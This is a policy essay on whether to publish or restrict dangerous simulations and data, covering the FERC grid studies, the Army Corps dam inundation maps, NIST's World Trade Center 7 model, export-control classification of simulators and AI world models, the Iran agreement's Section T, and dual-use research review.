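Suppressing the paper would have achieved little. The connection data was already public, so it added nothing new under RAND's test of whether an attacker could find the same information elsewhere, and better methods were already in print. Six months earlier, *Vulnerability Assessment for Cascading Failures in Electric Power Systems* (Baldick, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2008) had reviewed the main ways of analysing such failures, including models of power flow and of how a grid changes from moment to moment. Publication also let engineers show what was wrong with the simpler approach. If the work had stayed in a secret report, the error might have gone uncorrected and guided spending on security.

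That defence is weaker for a more accurate model. If the simulation had used a utility's own records and correctly identified the equipment whose loss would do the most damage, publishing it would have helped an attacker in a way that a crude network diagram does not. In 2014 the public learned that the federal government had produced a study much closer to this.

### The federal grid study reported in 2014

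Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees electricity transmission between states, used power-flow analysis to examine what would happen if attackers disabled important substations, where transformers change the voltage of the electricity. In March 2014 the *Wall Street Journal* reported their conclusion that losing a small number of substations could black out most of the United States. The newspaper did not print the list of sites.

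FERC's acting chair, Cheryl LaFleur, condemned the publication of such sensitive material. The Department of Energy's inspector general then examined how the commission had handled its analysis. The inspector general reported that at least one staff presentation should have been classified when it was created, which means the government's own controls had failed before a journalist had to decide what to print.

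A short conclusion is much harder to keep secret than a simulation. The input files for a national grid model would be of little use without specialist software and someone to run it, but an official can repeat the result from memory in one sentence. Potential attackers could learn from the newspaper's version that a small operation might have a very large effect, but not where to attack. In the risk estimate, it was more likely to raise the number of attempts than the chance that each would succeed.

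The disclosure may also have put useful pressure on utilities, but it did not prompt the main regulatory response. A few days before the article appeared, FERC had ordered the industry to write a standard for the physical protection of important substations. That order followed reports of a shooting attack on a substation in California.

In the years after September 11, FERC created a category called critical energy infrastructure information. It covers detailed engineering or vulnerability information that could help someone plan an attack, but not the general location of a facility. As with FERC's dam maps, people who want protected material normally have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so a researcher may be able to use a grid model but not share it. Applicants must also identify themselves and explain why they need the material.

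In December 2015, Congress exempted critical electric infrastructure information from freedom-of-information requests and told FERC to set penalties for officials who knowingly leak it. Congress also limited each designation to five years unless the government renews it. FERC added these requirements to its rules in 2016.

The category has since covered records quite different from blackout simulations. In 2020, staff at FERC and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes and enforces grid standards, decided to stop publishing notices of penalties for utilities that break the rules on protecting critical systems. An attacker might learn from such a notice which utility had weak defences. But without the notices, customers can't see whether their utility keeps breaking the rules, and researchers can't check whether regulators treat repeat offenders more severely.

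### Flood maps for dams

The US Army Corps of Engineers published its National Inventory of Dams online for years before the September 11 attacks. The inventory lists the location, size and type of tens of thousands of dams, most of which the Corps does not own. After the attacks, the Corps restricted access on security grounds, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *NICAR To Publish Long-Suppressed National Inventory of Dams* (2015).

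This first restriction covered site data and affected people checking on public safety. After severe spring floods in 2008, the *Des Moines Register* asked the Corps for the inventory. SEJ's *Corps Withholds Dam Inventory Data* (2008) reported that the Corps refused, although it had previously given the data to a journalists' association every year. Reporters could use the inventory to find local dams that were overdue for inspection. The locations of large dams were already available on road maps. In 2015 the journalists' data organisation NICAR prepared to publish most of the inventory again.

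The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Interim USACE Policy on Release of Inundation Maps* (2008) required staff to mark every copy "For Official Use Only" and banned the maps from the Corps' websites. As in a chemical reading room, engineers could display a map at a public meeting but could not hand out complete copies without approval from headquarters. They could give residents the part that showed their own locality.

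Even then, the Corps did not fully control access to the maps. It gave copies to local emergency managers and asked them not to share the maps, but accepted that state public-records laws might require them to. An attacker could therefore have tried several offices with different rules, and would have needed only one that had to release the maps.

The policy loosened in stages. The 2013 circular allowed the public to have fixed images, and the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers told its staff to label shared maps with their date and a warning that they might not match current conditions. By 2018 Corps commanders could release maps directly to the public if they judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to the staff briefing *USACE Emergency Action Plan Guidance* (Halpin, Sheeley and Rogers, 2018). The briefing opened with two recent emergencies, at dams in California and Texas, and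 listed closer work with emergency managers among the main changes from earlier guidance.

In October 2020 the Corps decided to publish the inundation maps. Until then, emergency authorities and other federal agencies had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to get them, according to the Corps' announcement, reproduced in DredgeWire's *USACE Publishes Policy Update for Inundation Maps* (2021). The Corps said that downstream communities needed the best available information to understand their risk and decide what to do in a flood. By January 2022 people could download and share the maps, according to DredgeWire's *The "New" National Inventory of Dams (NID)'s Redesigned Website* (2022). SEJ notes that the inventory still reserved a further layer of data for authorised users, mostly government officials.

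Because the maps are public, a resident who first learns of the danger from a siren can check one without signing an agreement and waiting for a reply. Home buyers, schools and hospitals can also use them, even if no emergency manager would have thought to send them a copy. In 2024 Paul reported that the Corps was still the only federal agency to have published such maps, so a household's access depends partly on which agency oversees the dam upstream.

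Five years of experience can set an upper limit on the risk, though a loose one. Suppose that nobody has attacked any of the Corps' roughly 740 dams since the maps went online. That would give about 3,700 dam-years without an attack. If $r$ is the yearly chance of an attack on each dam, and the dams are alike and independent, the highest rate that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

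$$(1-r)^{3700} = 0.05$$

This gives $r \approx 1/1{,}200$. The record would therefore be evidence against the claim that the maps raise the yearly risk at a typical dam by 1 in 300, the threshold in one of the invented break-even examples. It could not show whether the maps raise the risk by 1 in 18,000, the threshold in another. The Corps did not need that precision to decide, because it thought the benefit to residents was large and definite.

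Publishing is also much harder to reverse than withholding. The Corps could remove the maps from its website, but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded them. Its gradual approach let it learn from limited release first, although local communities had less information during those years.

### The World Trade Center 7 model

World Trade Center 7, a 47-storey office building, collapsed on the afternoon of September 11 after burning for about seven hours. Debris from the North Tower had started the fires. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that investigates major building failures, built computer models to work out how the fires brought the building down.

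In November 2008 Michael Quick asked NIST for the raw data behind the models. Eight months later NIST's director formally found that releasing some of the information "might jeopardize public safety". Specialists then began separating the sensitive files from the rest, and Quick sued before they finished. NIST eventually gave him 25,644 files and withheld 68,500, about 73% of the total.

The files NIST released contained structural models based on information that building designers generally have. NIST withheld its detailed models of how the building's parts were joined, the properties of the joints, and the components that represented parts breaking, all of which it had validated against actual events. It argued that an expert could use the withheld files to learn how to simulate collapses and how to destroy large buildings most effectively.

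In *Quick v. United States Department of Commerce* (2011), Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled that NIST could withhold records from a building investigation. The law on these investigations bars NIST from releasing information it receives if its director finds that disclosure might endanger the public. The Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold records that another law protects in this way, as long as its explanation is logical or plausible. The judge held that NIST had met that standard and had released everything it could reasonably separate from the protected material.

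The ruling is a weaker precedent on dangerous simulations than it may appear, because Quick did not dispute the decision to withhold the files. He argued mainly that he had won the case because NIST released some records after he sued. Kollar-Kotelly treated NIST's position as conceded, although she added that the evidence supported it. Quick did not ask the court to decide how much the files would help an attacker who already had engineering textbooks, commercial software and the long reports NIST had published, or whether models that NIST built itself count as information it "receives".

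NIST had a stronger case for withholding its files than an agency that withholds a rough map. Material failure is among the hardest things to simulate, and a model that engineers have checked against a real collapse contains knowledge that is difficult to recreate. But the files described a particular building that no longer exists. An attacker targeting another building would still need its drawings, its condition and the skill to adapt the model. The added risk comes from the method and the tested properties of the joints, which might apply to similar buildings.

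NIST used the investigation's findings to recommend changes to building standards, so engineers have good reason to check how sensitive the result is to the assumptions about the joints. They can read NIST's account of the model and run their own, but they cannot rerun NIST's model with one assumption changed.

Secrecy also gave an argument to people who reject the findings altogether. Architects & Engineers for 9/11 Truth (2022), an advocacy group that argues the collapse was a controlled demolition, was still challenging NIST's report in court two decades later. The group funded engineers at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, who built their own model and concluded in 2020 that fire had not caused the collapse. Outside reviewers can compare the two reports but can't trace every difference between the models, because NIST has withheld the decisive files. Publishing them would let other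 engineers test the group's claims directly, though it might not persuade the group.

Courts have continued to hear requests for this material. David Cole sued NIST for input data and analyses about one connection in the building, according to the court's *Memorandum Opinion*. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinion issued June 22, 2021* (2021) reports that a court let NIST withhold notes from its interviews with people who had worked for a tenant. That decision rested on a different provision of the same law, and interview notes raise questions of confidentiality more than of how to simulate a collapse.

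The provision that NIST used against Quick bars public release, but it seems to allow a smaller group of independent engineers to examine the files under a confidentiality agreement and publish their conclusions. Such a review could answer the main technical objection to withholding the model from the public.

### What the authorities protected

The choice of what to protect explains much of the difference between the cases.

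| Case | Restricted | Main cost | Did the restriction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | Results | Residents rarely see the figures, and some officials avoid them | Largely for the full collection, not for every figure |
| Grid paper of 2009 | Nothing | None from secrecy | Does not apply |
| Federal grid study reported in 2014 | Results and site data | Outsiders cannot check the conclusion | The conclusion leaked, but the newspaper withheld the sites |
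| Dams | Results and, for a time, the inventory | Residents and journalists had less information | Only in part, until the Corps chose to publish |
| World Trade Center 7 | Model data | Engineers cannot repeat the simulation | Yes, in the 2011 case |

Whether people could get the information elsewhere mattered more than how frightening the simulation looked. Most residents can't make their own flood map, so withholding one was more likely to deprive them than to deprive a capable attacker. By contrast, most residents had no use for the properties of a steel joint in World Trade Center 7, but someone trying to simulate a collapse would have struggled to get them elsewhere.

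Separating out sensitive material let each authority publish something, but the work was slow. NIST took about six months from its director's finding to its first release, then had to issue more files because of a technical error. The chemical agencies answered one common question with less work by letting residents enter an address and learn whether it was at risk, without giving them a national database. A flood service could do something similar for individual houses, but unless it limited or monitored queries, an attacker could rebuild the whole map by asking about thousands of houses.

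The authorities also had different incentives. The Justice Department would be held responsible for an attack that used published figures, and EPA for accidents that publicity might have prevented. NIST was deciding whether others could check its work. An agency in that position may have a sound security reason for secrecy, but it also benefits from secrecy if the work contains a mistake. NIST's decision would have been more credible if it had asked an independent engineer to confirm that the files were both sensitive and necessary to the conclusion.

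In all of these decisions, the agencies relied on expert judgement rather than a measurement of how much the information would help an attacker, and courts gave them considerable room to do so. The precedents can therefore show the burdens a restriction imposes and how restricted information still gets out, but they do not prove that similar material is dangerous.

The Corps' 2008 bulletin and 2013 circular had a practical advantage over the chemical rule because both carried expiry dates, so officials had a set time to reconsider what they were protecting. They extended the bulletin once, replaced it with the looser circular, and eventually published the maps.

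## Classifying a simulator under export and weapons controls

Officials judged the chemical, grid, dam and building simulations one at a time, whereas export law works from lists written in advance. An exporter looks for a product on the lists, and its entry there determines whether the exporter needs a government licence to send it abroad or share it with a foreign national at home. The lists rarely restrict transfers between Americans, so a favourable classification is no evidence that a simulator would be harmless in a domestic attacker's hands.

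The United States has two main lists. The State Department's Munitions List covers weapons and other military items. The Commerce Department's Control List covers goods with both civilian and military uses, along with less sensitive military equipment. Most ordinary products are on neither list and carry the label EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter can usually ship an EAR99 product without a licence, but not to an embargoed country or a barred buyer, and not if the exporter knows the customer will use it to develop nuclear weapons.

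### Simulators on the Munitions List

Four entries in *The United States Munitions List* (eCFR, current to 9 July 2026) matter most for simulators.

| Entry | What it covers | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| IX(b)(1) | Simulators of a particular crew station, mission system or weapon | The simulated item must belong to something on the list |
| IX(b)(4) | Software for modelling battle management, military test scenarios, the effects of listed weapons, or listed training devices | No other entry covers the software |
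| XIV(i) | Modelling tools for the design, development or use of chemical or biological weapons | Somebody developed or produced the tool with Defense Department funding |
| XVI(b) | Models of the environments that nuclear detonations create, and of their effects on equipment, structures or people | Nothing beyond the subject itself |

A crew station is a cockpit or another place where people operate the equipment, and a mission system performs a specifically military task, such as picking out targets. A simulator of a listed fighter's cockpit therefore falls under IX(b)(1), while one of an airliner's cockpit does not, even if both use the same flight physics.

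IX(b)(4) is worded much more broadly. It covers software that "can be used to model or simulate" the subjects it lists, without requiring that the software be "specially designed" for a military purpose. Many other entries do have that requirement, which lets an exporter argue that a product was made for something else. Read literally, IX(b)(4) would cover any general physics engine, because a skilled user could use one to simulate an explosion.

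Richardson's *Beware the real export compliance challenges of simulation software*, written after a 2014 reform of the export control lists, treats industrial modelling software as EAR99 in many cases because it only returns a mathematical output from data the user supplies. That reading is sensible, but a developer who advertises a general tool for predicting weapons effects would have trouble relying on it. An exporter who is unsure can ask the State Department for a formal ruling, known as a commodity jurisdiction determination.

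The nuclear entry, XVI(b), covers the blast, heat and radiation outside the weapon and the damage they do. Separate laws govern information about weapon design, and the US government screens people who ask for some of its nuclear simulation codes. XVI(b) is broad enough that, read literally, it would apply to a website that uses decades-old published formulas to draw blast circles on a map, yet such sites have operated openly for years.

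The chemical and biological entry, XIV(i), depends on whether the Defense Department paid for the simulator, and it lists three of the department's hazard-prediction programs as examples. A company that writes its own program to predict how gas would spread from a damaged chemical plant falls outside XIV(i), although the physics may be nearly the same. If the company adapted the program to model a listed chemical weapon, it would also have to consider IX(b)(4).

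None of the four entries sets a standard of accuracy, so a crude model and a carefully validated one have the same status. The list also has no entry for dam failures, blackouts or crowd movements. It covers a model of a building's response to a nuclear blast, but not a model of the same building in an ordinary fire. Probably no munitions entry would cover a privately built collapse model as good as NIST's model of World Trade Center 7.

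The State Department can fill such a gap quickly by using Category XXI to control an unlisted item until it amends the proper category. But Category XXI is meant for individual military articles, and using it to control civil engineering software would affect thousands of legitimate users.

### Status that depends on the simulated object

Richardson calls the rule behind IX(b)(1) "dependent classification", meaning that a simulator takes its status from the thing it simulates. The developer of a driving simulator has to classify the vehicle before classifying the simulator.

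The 2014 reform added a second level. If the simulated item is on the Munitions List, the simulator of its crew station is too. If the simulated item is not on the list but the simulator was specially designed for military training, the simulator falls under 0A614, the Commerce entry for military training equipment, and its software falls under 0D614. A simulator that fits neither description may fall under another Commerce entry or be EAR99.

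The rule is simple, but developers often lack the facts to apply it. A vehicle's status can depend on its armour or weapons, and a military customer may not want to describe them to a software company. The customer's own label may also be wrong. Richardson reports that after the reform some defence companies marked all their data as munitions data to avoid a detailed analysis. Other customers declared, without good grounds, that nothing they supplied was controlled.

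A simulator's status can also change while its code stays the same. Richardson names seven gas turbine engines as examples from Category XIX of the Munitions List. The paragraph that now lists engines by name includes five of those seven and four that Richardson does not mention. Richardson's other two might still meet one of the category's performance tests, but anyone relying on an old classification would have to check, so it helps to record the date of the list along with the result.

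### A worked example

A company might sell a general program for calculating heat, airflow and stress, which its customers use for boilers, car radiators and ventilation. It might later sell versions for turbine engines and driver training.

| What the company supplies | Likely status |
|---|---|
| The general program, without a customer's data | EAR99 |
| The general program, with help setting up a customer's data on a listed military engine | Program: EAR99. Data and help: Munitions List, Category XIX |
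| A version specially designed to predict conditions inside aircraft turbines | A Commerce entry for turbine software |
| A simulator of the driver's station in a listed armoured troop carrier | Munitions List, Category IX |
| A military training simulator of an unarmed, unarmoured army truck | Commerce entries 0A614 and 0D614 |
| A simulator of an ordinary delivery truck, for civilian drivers | EAR99 |

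The program in the first row has no military subject. It can solve equations for many objects, but it contains no details about any object until a user supplies them.

In the second row, a customer loads design data for the T700, an engine that Category XIX lists by name. This does not change the program's status under IX(b)(1), because an engine is not a crew station, a mission system or a weapon. But Category XIX also covers technical data directly related to the engine, so the customer's input files and any output that reveals the engine's design need protection as munitions data.

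The company's support staff can now break the law without exporting the program. If they help a foreign customer configure the T700 data or interpret the results, they may be providing a "defence service" under the rules, which generally requires approval. Passing the data to a foreign colleague in their own office can also count as an export. Richardson points out that the software processes controlled and uncontrolled data in the same way, so staff cannot tell from the output which kind they are handling. They have to ask the customer whether the data is controlled before opening the file, and sometimes check the answer.

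The third row is an exception to the idea that software without data is uncontrolled. Richardson cites Commerce entries for software specially designed to develop certain advanced turbines, and for software that predicts heat, mechanical behaviour and combustion inside aircraft engines. One entry refers to predictions validated with performance data from actual engines, so validation is part of what makes this software sensitive. The entries may have changed since Richardson wrote, so an exporter would need to check the current versions.

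The last three rows use the same driving physics. The armoured carrier is on the Munitions List, so a simulator with its driver's station falls under Category IX. The army truck falls under a Commerce entry for military vehicles, and Commerce also controls its training simulator. No military entry covers the delivery truck, so its simulator does not fall under one either. If the company replaced the truck's dashboard with the armoured carrier's and matched the carrier's controls, it would need to classify the simulator again.

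As with flood models, controls should therefore usually apply to loading the data rather than buying the program. But data about a civil site may be just as useful to an attacker as data about a military engine and still be on neither export list.

### World models and published software

Dependent classification requires a simulator to have a known subject, but a general world model's subject depends on what its user requests. Someone could ask Genie 4 for the inside of an armoured vehicle and get a convincing scene. Unless the model had been trained on accurate records of that vehicle, the vehicle's controls would be largely invented. IX(b)(1) would then be a poor fit, because the scene would not replicate the operation of a real crew station.

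IX(b)(4) is harder to rule out, because someone could use a world model to depict the effects of a listed weapon. The list exempts combat games that contain no controlled tactics or "item signatures" (how a particular item appears to a sensor), but only from the entry on training equipment in paragraph (a) of Category IX, and simulators are in paragraph (b). The most reasonable reading is that a general model is not a weapons-effects simulator merely because it can draw an explosion. However, the text could be read differently, and there seems to be no public ruling on a world model.

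A developer who trains a general model further on military data has a weaker case that the model falls outside the controls. Category IX lists infrared scene generators as training equipment, so a world model trained to reproduce the heat signatures of particular vehicles would need closer review than one that generates street scenes.

Simulators trained on controlled data are also hard to classify, because there is no settled legal test for when a model's parameters contain that data. If a contractor trains a model on secret performance records and then deletes the records, a customer might still be able to recover some of the figures by querying the model. Before release, the contractor could have engineers without access to the records try to recover figures this way. If they succeeded, it would be hard to argue that the parameters contained no technical data.

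Commerce's rules do not apply to most software that its owner has published, meaning released for anyone to get and pass on without restriction. Free flood software would normally qualify, as would an open-weight world model whose licence allows redistribution. A model shared only with approved researchers would not, so a developer who screens users takes on export-control obligations that a developer who releases the model to everyone can avoid.

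That is an awkward incentive, but the exemption has a practical basis. As with the Corps' flood maps, nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded, and a licence requirement would burden researchers who exchange ordinary scientific work. However, the exemption doesn't account for the risk added by the first publication. The rule treats software as public only after the most important decision, whether to publish it, has been made.

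The Munitions List has a separate exclusion for information in the public domain, but developers cannot assume that posting something online makes it exempt. In a dispute that began in 2013 over design files for 3D-printed guns, the State Department maintained that posting controlled technical data online required its approval. When the government later moved most such files to Commerce's rules, Commerce wrote an exception that kept them controlled even if they were published on the internet. Commerce could write a similar exception for a narrow class of simulators.

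A developer who offers a simulator only as an online service does not hand over the program, and the Commerce Department has generally not treated remote use of software as an export of the software. The results may still be controlled if they reveal technical data about a listed item. Dams and buildings are on neither control list, so a foreign user could run a powerful simulator of one through a website without the developer exporting anything listed.

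### The ban on nuclear weapon models in the Iran agreement

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six other countries went further than an export control, which governs the movement of software across a border. Section T of the agreement's first annex barred Iran from designing, developing, acquiring or using computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. The ban covered even running a program that Iranians had written without foreign help.

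Section T also banned certain explosive detonation systems and high-speed measuring equipment, but Iran could seek approval to use those for non-nuclear purposes under monitoring. There was no such procedure for computer models. The distinction has some logic, because oil exploration laboratories use multi-point detonation systems, whereas a model of a complete nuclear weapon has no obvious civilian use. However, such a model combines calculations of shock waves, material behaviour and neutron movement, each of which has uses in civilian research. Section T did not specify how many of these components a scientist could combine before they became a model of a weapon.

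In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said of Section T of the JCPOA that "our tools are limited" and that more clarification would help. Opponents of the agreement argued that inspectors could not verify Section T. Blanc (2017), in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, replied that they could. Blanc had worked on implementing the agreement at the US State Department, so he knew it well and had a stake in its success.

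Blanc argued that the agreement and the UN Security Council had given the IAEA the job, and that the agency had reported in August 2017 that it was doing it. The agency reportedly believed it could fulfil 90 to 95% of its Section T duties under the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access than an ordinary safeguards agreement. For the rest, it could use the agreement's special access procedure at both military and civilian sites. It had not yet faced a situation outside its normal powers.

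The 90 to 95% figure covered all of Section T, and Blanc did not give a separate estimate for computer models, which are probably the hardest part to inspect. Under the special procedure, Iran and the IAEA had 14 days from a request for access to agree on it. If they failed, a commission of the parties had up to seven days to decide, by consensus or by at least five of eight votes, and Iran then had three days to comply. Uranium work can leave traces that inspectors find years later, but someone could move or erase a computer file well within those 24 days.

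The IAEA wanted Iran to declare its past work and equipment as a baseline, but Blanc thought any declaration would be incomplete and misleading, and that intelligence would be a more reliable guide to where inspectors should look. If that is right, detecting a banned model depended mostly on informants, intercepted messages or stolen documents, and the right to enter a building was useful mainly for following up on what those sources revealed.

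The agency also wanted the parties to agree on technical specifications for suspicious equipment. Blanc objected that a precise list might in effect permit anything just below its limits, and preferred to judge each case in context. Russia, wary of letting the IAEA expand into disarmament, was reluctant to give it new tools for Section T. Judging by context suits simulations, since the same shock-wave code may have an innocent use in one laboratory and be part of a weapons programme in another. But it leaves more room for political disagreement.

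Seven years later, Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024), in *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, argued that Iran was probably breaking the ban. They surveyed several hundred recent Iranian scientific papers and examined 157 on modelling potentially relevant to nuclear weapons. They concluded that Iran was spreading weapons-related work across universities under civilian cover, modifying open-source codes and improving them with experimental results. They thought this could shorten the time Iran would need to build a weapon once it decided to.

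The papers are good evidence that Iran had people who could run and adapt relevant codes, but weaker evidence of a violation. Gorwitz and colleagues chose the 157 papers for their relevance to weapons, and many of the methods also have civilian uses, as their account of cover stories implies. Researchers could compare the count with the number of similar papers from a country that nobody suspects of seeking nuclear weapons. If that country's universities published almost as many in proportion to their size, the count would be little evidence of Iran's intentions. A file combining the components into a model of a device would be far stronger evidence, but a government hiding such work would not publish it.

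Section T has no expiry date, but it no longer works as a restriction because the arrangements for enforcing it are gone. The United States left the agreement in 2018. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany started the process of restoring UN sanctions, which returned the following month over objections from Iran, Russia and China. On 18 October 2025, when the Security Council resolution endorsing the agreement was originally due to expire, Iran declared it was no longer bound by the agreement's limits.

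The older Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons from manufacturing them, but it does not mention computer models, and experts have long disagreed about how early in a weapons programme the ban applies. Section T removed that doubt for one state and one kind of simulation. It would be a poor template for a ban on simulating dam failures or building collapses, because engineers need to simulate the whole event, not just its components.

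### Controls based on computing power

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that, for the first time, would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced AI models. It covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, except those with published weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

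The rule had no entry for simulation. A closed world model above the threshold could have fallen under it, but because of the computing used in training, whatever the model predicted. Specialist simulators can be far smaller. The two parts of 3D World Simulator, the robot model that Wang, Chou and colleagues built, each took about 16 hours, or 57,600 seconds, to train on one graphics card. If the card performed a generous $10^{15}$ operations a second, the total was

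$$2 \times 57{,}600 \times 10^{15} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{20}$$

That is more than 800,000 times below the threshold. A physics-based flood code has no training run, so a threshold on training compute cannot apply to it, however accurate its forecasts. Such thresholds are a poor way to find tools that do one dangerous thing well, though they may be a reasonable way to find general models with many abilities.

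China has proposed a similar threshold. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its export catalogue. The catalogue has one part for technologies that nobody may export and a longer part for restricted ones, according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023), which is a translation of an earlier version by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

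The official notice, carried by the state news agency Xinhua in *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), groups the AI items under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and does not name simulators as a group. Comments closed on 15 November. Until a final version takes effect, companies must register before they sell or license any listed technology abroad, or before a foreign owner takes control of it.

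*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in a Chinese news magazine, describes draft restrictions on a large model's core technology. They would apply if the model met any one of three tests: at least $10^{26}$ operations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. The draft exempts technology that is already public. 荣 gives the example of Kimi K3 and ERNIE 5.0, which both exceed 2 trillion parameters. The open version of Kimi K3 would escape the restrictions, but ERNIE 5.0 could not use that exemption because it is closed.

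Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. This comes closer to dependent classification. A model trained on protected records of China's power grid might be barred from export because of those records, if officials counted it as a large model. US controls have no general equivalent for civilian infrastructure, and Zhang and colleagues observe that export controls largely do not cover the physical data behind world models.

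China's proposal would also leave online access mostly unrestricted. A ministry spokesman quoted in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) said that installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface would not. The ministry also promises automatic licences for releasing AI technology as open source. These choices protect China's control of its technology while letting its companies find foreign customers, but they would do little to stop a foreign user from asking a hosted model for a dangerous prediction.

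The item closest to simulation covers agents that make decisions in fast-changing situations. According to 荣, an agent would have to meet several tests together, including reacting within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least ten units, and beating more than 90% of humans on standard game benchmarks. 荣 thinks this could affect Chinese companies whose programs play strategy games better than professionals, though not the games they sell. In World Labs' terms, such an agent is a planner. The draft would restrict the agent, but companies might still be free to export the simulated world in which it trained.

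## How life-science and machine-learning reviewers judge dual-use work

Export lists apply to products that already exist. For two decades, biologists and their funders have worked on decisions that come earlier, about whether to do risky research at all and how much of it to publish. One of the first public disputes over these decisions was about a simulation.

### The milk-supply paper

In 2005 Lawrence Wein of Stanford University and Yifan Liu, a graduate student there, modelled a terrorist putting a toxin into the US milk supply. They estimated how many people would fall ill and what the attack would cost the economy, depending on factors such as how soon someone noticed it. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) accepted the paper and planned to publish it in late May. Stewart Simonson, who ran emergency preparedness at the US health department, asked the journal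 not to. PNAS held the paper for about a month, then posted it without substantive changes (Check, 2005, *Bioterror paper gets online*).

Simonson called the paper a "road map for terrorists", according to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*. He objected to its detail about doses and weak points in the supply chain. HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* quotes a department spokesman as saying that the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with any dire consequences.

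In an editorial, Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, gave his reasons for publishing the paper. He thought a terrorist would learn nothing useful about doses from it, and he could find nothing else in it that mattered to an attacker and was not already on the web. He also argued that because many of the government's food-protection guidelines were voluntary, state officials and members of the public who knew of the danger could press companies to follow them. Wein made the same point more bluntly, telling Check that neither industry nor government had made any "perceptible move" from thinking about food safety to thinking about food security.

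Alberts asked whether an attacker could get the information elsewhere, as RAND had asked about maps a year earlier. His answer has the same weakness as RAND's because it applies better to the model's inputs than to the forecast produced from them. Simonson objected to the combined detail but offered no evidence that it would help an attacker. As with the chemical-plant figures, a small trial with public sources could have narrowed the disagreement.

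Other critics thought that both sides took the model too seriously. A critique on the website of the Federation of American Scientists called it "a mathematical model built upon a thin supposition regarding what terrorists can do". Wein and Liu assumed that the attackers already had a large amount of the toxin, but the critics doubted that attackers could make it. On this view, the paper was a poor guide both for an attacker and for anyone deciding how much to spend on defence. The same doubt applies to most simulators of deliberate damage, because they assume that an attack happens and calculate its consequences.

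The dispute improved one estimate. Academy staff learned from a meeting with government officials that milk processing had changed since 2001 in a way that probably made the country safer than the model suggested, which peer reviewers had not caught. Reviewers of a simulator therefore have good reason to consult the people who run the real system, even without giving them a veto.

Wein had tried to do so. He told CBS News that he had discussed the work the previous autumn with the health department, the White House, the Department of Homeland Security and the dairy industry. A health department official then asked for the paper. Wein sent it and took the silence that followed as consent. By the time Simonson objected, reporters had copies, so delaying publication could protect some of the details for a few weeks but not the idea.

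In 2003 many journals had promised to give dual-use papers a special security review, and PNAS had given this paper one. Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, told Check that the promise was not enough and that editors needed "real guidelines". *Protecting Sensitive Information*, an article in the journal *Homeland Security Affairs*, puts more trust in authors, arguing that they should show restraint in publishing infrastructure weaknesses and imagined attacks, and that this does not require formal limits on speech. Restraint is easy to organise, but it depends on each author's guess about what is dangerous, and Wein and Simonson had disagreed about that.

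### The 2024 review procedure

Simonson was objecting to finished work. US life-science policy has since moved most of the decision forward to the grant proposal, when a researcher can still change the experiment. The clearest account of the procedure is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which merged three earlier policies. It works in six steps:

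1. The lead researcher compares the plan with a list of biological agents and a list of experimental outcomes, and tells the funder if it seems to match.
2. The funder judges the science first. A proposal that it would reject anyway needs no security review.
3. A committee of at least five people at the researcher's institution decides whether the work falls within the policy.
4. The committee and the researcher write an assessment of risks and benefits and a draft plan for reducing the risks.
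5. The funding agency decides whether the benefits justify the risks. For the most dangerous work, a panel from outside the office that would pay for it gives advice first.
6. The experiment starts only after the agency approves the plan. The researcher then reports once or twice a year, and the committee reviews the plan at least annually.

Ordinary dual-use work came under review only if it met three conditions. It had to involve a listed agent, such as one whose possession the government already regulates. Experts had to expect it to produce one of nine outcomes, which included making a pathogen spread more easily or making it harder to detect or treat. Finally, someone had to be able to pose a significant threat by misusing the resulting knowledge or product with little or no modification. A second category, with tighter review, covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic and listed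 only four outcomes.

Under the policy, specialists "expect" an outcome if they think it has a "non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident it will happen, but an outcome that is technically possible and highly unlikely doesn't count. People who argue about simulators have no such agreed threshold, which is one reason claims about what a tool could "theoretically" do are so hard to act on.

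The written assessment had to address whether the benefits exceeded the risks. For the pandemic category, reviewers also had to find that no safer method would answer the same question equally well, that the institution could respond to an accident or a security breach, and that the researchers would communicate the results responsibly. The plan therefore covered publication as well as laboratory safety.

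If the committee found that the work was outside the policy, the researcher carried on as usual. A researcher could appeal against the committee's classification. The agency could approve the work with the plan, ask for changes or refuse funding. A committee might sometimes see no adequate measure except not doing the research or not publishing it, and the policy suggested consulting the funder in that case. The institution had 90 days to submit its plan and the agency aimed to respond within another 90, so a review could add six months to a project.

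### The rules since May 2025

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order also directed agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. But the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that the United States has no overarching law on laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties. Apart from the rules on possessing certain agents, federal policy does not regulate most privately funded research.

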